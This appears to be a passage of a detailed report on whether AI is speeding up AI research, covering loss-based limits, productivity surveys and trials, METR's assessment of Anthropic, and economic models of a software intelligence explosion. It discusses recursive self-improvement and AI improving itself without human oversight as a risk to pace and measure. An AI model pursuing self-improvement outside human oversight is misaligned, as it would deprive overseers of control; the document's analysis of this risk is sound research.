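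A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute when training methods improve. If a company finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute, a compute limit lets it build a much better model, while a loss limit still stops it at the same loss. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity a natural metric for many schemes to pace AI development.

Kaplan also wants shared measures that help prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But he objects to relying on loss alone, because large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. Ivanov estimates that a limit would at most halve the pace of progress, even if the open-weight results carried over to the leading companies.

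According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also sees problems with how companies would react to a limit. The limit would encourage them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties. A company waiting at the limit could also use the time to find better training methods.

That last objection is stronger if gw is right about OpenAI, because the fall in 2026 would then be an example of delayed progress arriving all at once. Suppose a company waited for a year while its available compute grew fivefold and its efficiency threefold. Its next run could use 15 times as much effective compute, enough to remove 39% of the loss above the floor in one step. Closely spaced limits would make that step smaller, provided the company stopped at each limit.

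Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. A loss of 0.7 on OpenAI's private code can't be compared with a loss on Anthropic's data, and loss also depends on the tokenizer. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token solves only the tokenizer problem. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same family, which would at least show how quickly each company's models are improving.

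Even within one family, a company could make its loss look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. An inspector would notice that, but a company that kept its loss slightly too high by subtler means would be much harder to catch, especially if only the company had access to the base model and the test text.

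## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. It is harder to tell how much faster this makes the models improve, partly because people use "speed-up" for four different quantities:

- **Coding speed:** how much faster someone finishes a given piece of code.
- **Researcher output:** how much more a researcher gets done overall, including planning, reading and meetings.
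- **Research pace:** how much faster a company finds better methods.
- **Capability growth:** how much faster its models improve.

A large gain in coding speed can have almost no effect on how fast AI capability grows. Suppose a project takes a researcher 16 days, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The coding now takes one day instead of eight, so the project takes 9 days and the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done.

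Finding better methods also takes experiments, and the researcher has no more chips than before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Thomas Kwa of METR cites, suggests that the pace of research could depend on researchers' output and computing power roughly as

research pace = output^0.55 × compute^0.45

On that formula, 1.8 times the output makes research 1.4 times as fast. But efficiency gains from better methods are only one part of growth in effective compute. At the usual rates, efficiency adds 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and training compute adds 0.70, for a total of 1.18. Speeding up only the efficiency part raises the total to 1.35. If capability keeps pace with effective compute, it grows only 15% faster.

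| Quantity | Gain in the example |
|---|---|
| Coding speed | 8 times |
| Researcher output | 1.8 times |
| Research pace | 1.4 times |
| Capability growth | 1.15 times |

Real gains could be larger, since agents also help with work other than coding and researchers can switch to projects that need more code.

### Trials and surveys

The best-known experiment on coding speed found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI partly explains the misjudgement.

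METR's (2026) follow-up, reported in February, did not find the slowdown again. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR put little weight on the size of the gain because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others did not submit the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it helped most. The same reluctance has made randomised trials of this kind hard to run.

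Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the 2025 trial is a reason to distrust them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and tried to separate speed from value. For example, AI can help a researcher build a dashboard much faster, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

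Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It found public results for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In March 2026, their median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much as they would without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would leave the company as well off as if it had no AI but its employees could somehow work four hours in every hour. Redwood Research thought AI was very unlikely to be helping the company that much. By October, staff voting with emoji in Slack polls put the gain at about 12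 times on average, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

A bad survey can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and with fewer than 20 people surveyed, each answer was worth at least five percentage points.

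METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but relied on other evidence. It has since recommended asking managers about the value of their teams' work, because managers already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money. Until companies do that, staff answers of fourfold or twelvefold are fair evidence that staff find the newest models more useful than the previous ones, but they don't reliably show how much more staff achieve.

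### Eight times as much code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Merging means adding finished code to the shared software.) Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked longer on their own. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

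Kwa tried to work out what it implies for researcher output. The simplest version multiplies two kinds of work:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

The result is higher than the 1.8 in the opening example because that example kept code and other work in fixed proportions. On that assumption, code output could at most double, since the 16-day project would still take 8 days even if coding took no time. Anthropic's engineers increased their code output eightfold, so they must have found uses for a lot of additional code, though perhaps not very valuable ones.

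Kwa then varied how well extra code can substitute for other work, assuming engineers produce eight times as much code in each case. If code substitutes poorly, they would spend only 17% of their time coding, and AI would have to make them 23 times as fast at it. If it substitutes very well, they would spend 95% of their time coding and would need to be only 4.2 times as fast. Overall output rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second. Kwa attributes this similarity to coincidence, because the effects happen to cancel when code output rises by a factor near *e*², or 7.4.

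Other assumptions matter more:

- If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.
- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' finished work contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Discounting Anthropic's figure by 1.8, a rough central value, brings the gain down to about 2.
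- Engineers may be writing code that they would never have bothered with before. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a program that draws a map of all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. The calculation also fixes the share of time spent coding at one half, which Kwa admits is very uncertain. If the share were 30%, eight times the code would give only 1.9 times the output, before any discount for wordy code. So "more than twofold" is plausible, but less certain than the narrow ranges suggest.

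Either way, the estimate covers only the second of the four quantities. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate that a 2.8-fold gain in output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's view in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

### Agents at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time each month had been less than people's.

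In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson fitted a trend to the spending figures. Monthly doubling can't last long, because it would multiply use by 4,096 in a year and take the median researcher's spending from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day.

These figures measure inputs to research, and an hour of agent time isn't worth a fixed amount of human time. The evidence on results is more mixed. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions, which suggests agents have removed some delays.

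Agents still needed substantial supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

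High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Those decisions will take up a growing share of the time if agents speed up everything else. OpenAI expects something like this and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures.

### When AI improves its own training

In a few cases, AI has made training AI models faster by a directly measurable amount. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

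The two percentages are consistent if the operation took up about 5% of the training time. The model did improve the process that produces its successors, but a 1% saving equals about three days of progress at the usual threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

Anthropic tests each new model by having it try to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's training costs have not necessarily fallen by as much, because engineers have already spent years tuning the code for its largest runs, leaving much less to gain.

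### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of this evidence is about activity inside a company, and progress has to be inferred from it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, starts from the progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models.

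According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or near 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

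The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most fitted the data about equally well.

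When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and weaken the finding. Another is that Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than its competitors do, which would not weaken the finding. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

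METR had other evidence, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of what the team had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

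METR decided its methods and conclusions without Anthropic's approval. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Looking fast could have attracted investors but made the company seem reckless to regulators, so it's hard to say whether Anthropic had more to gain from appearing fast or slow.

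### A jump or a steeper climb

Judging only by the models it has released, Anthropic may simply have made one unusually good model and otherwise kept to its old pace. Its own trend line, fitted to its models up to Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. The next model, Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the line.

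Results from later models can show whether progress jumped once or sped up. If it jumped once, new models of the same class should stay about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview was. If it sped up, they should move further and further above the line. In autumn 2026, the most useful data points came from models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each one by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models.

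Brinsa explains that these models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that adding them to the data raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and thinks the jump alone can no longer explain the scores.

A jump combined with a smaller acceleration can still explain METR's graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw the graph in several ways. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the steeper trend began ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to use the new model. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled.

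| Analysis of AECI scores | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 times |

The scores are too few and too uncertain to choose between 1.6 and 1.9. The difference still matters for identifying the cause, because a company can produce a jump by training a larger model, without any help from AI.

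### How much of it AI caused

METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The interviews suggest how AI might have helped. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried many more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. dprkay quotes one who preferred an explanation that Anthropic replaced in the report with the words "redacted non-AI factor".

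nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got its boost from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did is another candidate. If AI agents had added a second boost on top of the one from reasoning models, nostalgebraist would expect the best models in the industry to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

The conclusion about training compute doesn't rule out this idea, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the usual rate. METR was well placed to check for such a shift, since it saw separate figures for each kind of training, but outsiders can't repeat the check. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, but nostalgebraist could still be right about how the acceleration began.

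The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways. AI was still mainly assisting people, and METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

The share matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when capability grows twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale documents only that it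 "may imminently" do so.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. But the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated from the figures there that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

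### Working backwards from a doubling

If AI really has doubled the growth of capability, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra follows the chain from the opening example in the opposite direction:

1. Better methods are only one of the sources of growth, so they must arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since AI may not be the whole cause.
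2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the gain in output has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the 12-times figure from Anthropic's Slack polls. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because the polls have all the faults of staff surveys, and changing the value in the first step from 2 to 3 more than doubles the answer to the second.

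By the same chain of reasoning, METR's finding implies a much larger gain in output than Kwa's. Suppose that methods, including post-training, improve by a factor of 10 a year and training compute grows by a factor of 5. Kwa's 2.5-fold gain in output would then make research 1.7 times as fast and capability growth 1.4 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone made capability grow about 1.7 times as fast. For the formula to give that result, output would have to rise more than fourfold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

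Different dates may explain part of the gap, because Kwa's figure comes from code written in the spring and METR's judgment is about October. Code output per person at Anthropic had risen from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter, so it was probably higher again by autumn. Kwa also assumed that AI helped only with code. Alternatively, the true acceleration may be nearer the bottom of METR's range, where the two estimates would agree. Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress are the most direct evidence, but they are among the evidence that the company removed.

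## Whether faster research keeps accelerating

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the software feedback loop accelerates only if the gain in research capacity outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The growth model

Economists have a standard model for this, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace to work by Charles Jones in 1995 on productivity in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it relates software efficiency, A, to research input, R, which can be the number of researchers:

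growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the units. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate or wait for each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress at 71% of their old pace once efficiency has doubled. Solomonoff's 1985 equations included neither effect (λ = 1 and β = 0), which is partly why they reached infinity so soon.

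While people do the research, research input R grows at a rate that doesn't depend on efficiency A. Efficiency can then grow at a constant rate only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β, written *r*, is the returns to research. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of research input eventually brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

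Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 0.5 and a starting doubling time of 7.6 months, which is equivalent to the usual threefold yearly gain.

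| λ | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 6.3 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 8.8 years |

In the top row, the doublings shorten quickly enough that infinitely many would fit into nine and a half years. Real efficiency has physical limits, so *r* must fall below 1 before that time is up. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but after ten doublings the next one takes twice as long as the first.

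These two cases differ by less than the word "explosion" suggests. Whether *r* exceeds 1 determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, and how quickly that happens depends on the difference between λ and β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes *r* about 1.4 and each doubling 24% shorter than the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. If λ were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, this would take 44 months.

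### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil and colleagues had their best data on computer chess. They took 255 measurements of how efficiently the chess program Stockfish plays, and used the number of tests its developers ran each day as the research input. For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of efficiency growth, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in the field. Ho and Whitfill (2025) later applied this second method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

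| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Language models | about 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but the estimate for chess, which has by far the best data, is below 1. A cruder method misleadingly puts chess above 1 too. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, three times the careful estimate. This shortcut works only when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time.

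Because there is only one growth rate per field, the result also depends on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Erdil and colleagues started with a range for *r* of roughly 0.03 to 37 and used the one observation to narrow it. This is reasonable, but it can't test whether the model is right.

λ and β are even harder to estimate separately, because research input and efficiency usually rise together. In data on the US economy, the two are so closely correlated that 67 years of observations are about as useful for this as three. The λ of 1.40 used in the 17-month calculation is therefore very uncertain. It is also implausible, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect some of them to get in each other's way.

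Counting authors misses research that spills over from other fields. Language models use residual connections, for example, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. In natural-log units, its spending on compute grew by 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of language models by 1.1. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, *r* is

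1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Changing the measure of research input therefore halves *r* for the same kind of model, from clearly above the threshold to just below it. The second measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*.

Estimates of *r* depend just as much on how output is measured. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who examined the same question in 2025, objected that such estimates assume efficiency grows only threefold a year. Epoch AI agrees that this is too low and prefers its own guess of tenfold, which includes post-training. Because *r* is a ratio of logarithmic growth rates, changing the assumption from threefold to tenfold multiplies it by 2.1, which would bring the OpenAI figure to about 2.

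Another problem is that the estimates for language models use training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, and therefore on inference efficiency. Better training could produce cleverer researchers instead of more of them, and nobody knows how many average researchers equal one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues think that very many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for a genius, in which case the true returns are higher than these figures.

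### When people still do part of the work

The derivation assumed that AI does all the research. If people must do a tenth of it, and every kind of task is needed in fixed proportions, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however many AI researchers there are.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this difficulty, in which AI progress increases the research that each unit of computing power supplies and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example, making AI more efficient leaves the tenfold ceiling unchanged, while reducing the human share from 10% to 5% raises it to twentyfold. Acceleration before full automation therefore depends heavily on how fast AI takes over new kinds of task, which *r* doesn't measure.

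Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far are too small for the loop to sustain itself, though newer systems are probably getting close. They point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three uses of compute that could each slow research: experiments, running the AI researchers, and training the next model. Most of the debate is about experiments.

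The crux is how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, clever planning can make up for a shortage of compute almost without limit. If it is below 1, extra researchers add less and less, and the pace approaches a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when efficiency would explode on fixed hardware. In the notation used above, with γ as the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

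| Substitution between researchers and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

Ho and Whitfill use the middle case, in which γ is two-thirds. The combined value is then a third of *r*, so *r* must exceed 3 for the combined value to be above 1. None of their estimates of *r* is that high. For the OpenAI measure to reach 3, efficiency would have to be growing more than thirtyfold a year.

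The ceiling in the last row can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of 0.83, at which compute and researchers are only mild complements. On that assumption, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. Ideas would still get harder to find, so the pace would then fall. With β at 0.5, it would return to its starting level after about ten doublings of efficiency, but those ten would take only about 18 months instead of more than six years. A process that fizzles out by the economists' definition could therefore still produce a thousandfold gain in efficiency. At a σ of 0.5, with equal weights on compute and labour, software progress could speed up by at most a factor of two.

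### Two measurements of substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies spend their money. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if it can easily replace labour, companies should have bought much more of it per employee. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

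They then assumed that research needs a certain number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than a certain amount of compute. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because the largest models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. Companies paid for them anyway, which suggests that researchers can't substitute for experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

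Neither estimate is very reliable. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The first version's estimate stayed above 1 when they left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1.

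The disagreement shows that the required size of experiments matters. When methods become twice as efficient, an experiment that reaches a given level of performance needs half the compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many. If experiments at that level remained informative, research compute would in effect grow along with the number of AI researchers. But the company's best model also improves, and if experiments must keep up with it, the chips can run only as many as before.

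Scaling laws let researchers predict some properties of large training runs from small ones, but Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. AI researchers might learn to extrapolate better from small experiments. A company that could rely on experiments a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many, but this gain would happen only once. The number would keep growing only if extrapolation kept improving. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Such a trial would provide better evidence than further analysis of company accounts.

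### Millions of researchers at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run an automated workforce equivalent to about 20 million human researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model writes on a research task that takes a person a working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

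Under the standard model with λ at 0.6, a company that went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress about 250 times as fast, or a year's worth every day and a half. The model is clearly missing something, since a large training run alone can take three months. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the missing factor is a limit on how much research can usefully be done at the same time.

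Extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output by repeating the same work, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Some research must also happen in sequence, because one experiment may depend on the result of another and the steps within a training run must follow each other. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner.

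Trammell calls the means of dividing and combining work "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example, and so is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. This technology improves too, and what happens depends on how fast:

- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard model's answer doesn't change.
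- If it falls behind but still improves quickly, progress accelerates more slowly.
- If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but the pace then stays level.

As a rough estimate, suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A to the power *p*. Once that limit applies, the growth rate is proportional to A^(*p*λ − β), so it accelerates only if *p* exceeds β/λ, or 1/*r*. With *r* at 1.2, *p* must be above 0.83. With *r* at 1.9, a *p* of 0.53 is enough. The higher the returns to research, the more coordination problems can limit the number of useful researchers without stopping the acceleration.

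The argument weakens the case for an explosion, but it isn't a reason to expect none. In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. AI systems doing research also have advantages over people, because new copies start with everything the others know and can exchange code and results without years of training. But copies of one model have the same blind spots. A hundred identical Einsteins, for example, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

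Nobody has measured *p*. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, for a fixed time, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much that size can change.

Steps that must happen in sequence, such as training runs, may become a constraint early. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6, which is shorter than a three-month training run. For the loop to keep accelerating, companies would have to train models in less time or improve existing ones through post-training. Both are possible, but it is unknown how far either can go.

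### Gains that depend on larger models

All these estimates of *r* for AI come from years in which training compute grew enormously. If some of the efficiency gains came from that growth, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the estimates are too high because they include progress that came from chips rather than research. Forethought's doubling times, 7 months with growing compute budgets and 13 months with a fixed one, allow a rough correction. Research input was the same in both cases, so *r* at fixed compute is 7/13 of the usual figure. For language models, that reduces *r* from 1.9 to about 1.0.

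This correction almost cancels the one for faster progress, since 2.1 × 7/13 is about 1.1. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't include this calculation but also finds the net effect unclear, though its author now thinks an explosion is less likely than before. The correction may be too small, because most of the fixed-budget gain came from adopting the transformer. But it may be too large for post-training, where better data and better training problems could raise capability without a larger model.

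The most valuable methods may take a lot of compute to discover as well as to use. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports University of Chicago research which found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. That favours Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which AI researchers can't run enough large experiments. An automated workforce might still discover a method that works very well at today's scale, but human researchers have rarely done so.

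### The slower loops through hardware

AI can also help design better chips and produce more of them. Each creates its own feedback loop, because additional computing power runs more AI researchers and experiments.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Delay before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Methods, data and code | From almost none to the length of a training run |
| Chip design | Performance of each chip | About two years between chip generations, plus time to manufacture and install them |
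| Chip production | Number of chips | Years, to build factories, data centres and power supplies |

A software improvement can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready. A better chip design must first be manufactured, and the chips then need a data centre, which takes about 2.1 years to build at gigawatt scale. If each cycle of the software loop takes three months, eight cycles can finish before the first improved chips arrive. AI already helps with chip design, but designing chips faster doesn't shorten manufacturing or data centre construction.

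Delays may also grow with the size of the project. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed for the next tenfold increase. On that assumption, the delays accumulate until a cluster that simple extrapolation puts around 2030 arrives around 2035. AI would have to speed up construction considerably just to maintain the present trend.

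The hardware loops face a lower threshold. They add experiments as well as researchers, so a shortage of compute can't stop them in the same way. Erdil and colleagues use a simple model of a whole economy in which output depends on machines raised to a power α, and part of the output becomes new machines that also do research. Growth explodes if *r* + α exceeds 1. They estimate an *r* of only about 0.25 for the US economy, far too low for ideas alone to make growth explode. But if machines could do most of the work of building more machines, α might rise above 0.75, which would be enough. Chip production would need capable robots to approach that level.

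Hardware also grows without any help from AI, so assuming a fixed stock is too pessimistic for anything longer than a short burst. In the middle case, compute counts for two-thirds of research. If the stock of chips grows 2.7-fold a year and AI does all the other work, software efficiency settles into steady growth of about fourfold a year when *r* is 0.96, and about 13-fold when it is 1.4. These rates leave out the one-time jump when automation first arrives. At the lower value of *r*, fully automating research would in the long run raise the yearly software gain only from the threefold that people already achieve to about fourfold.

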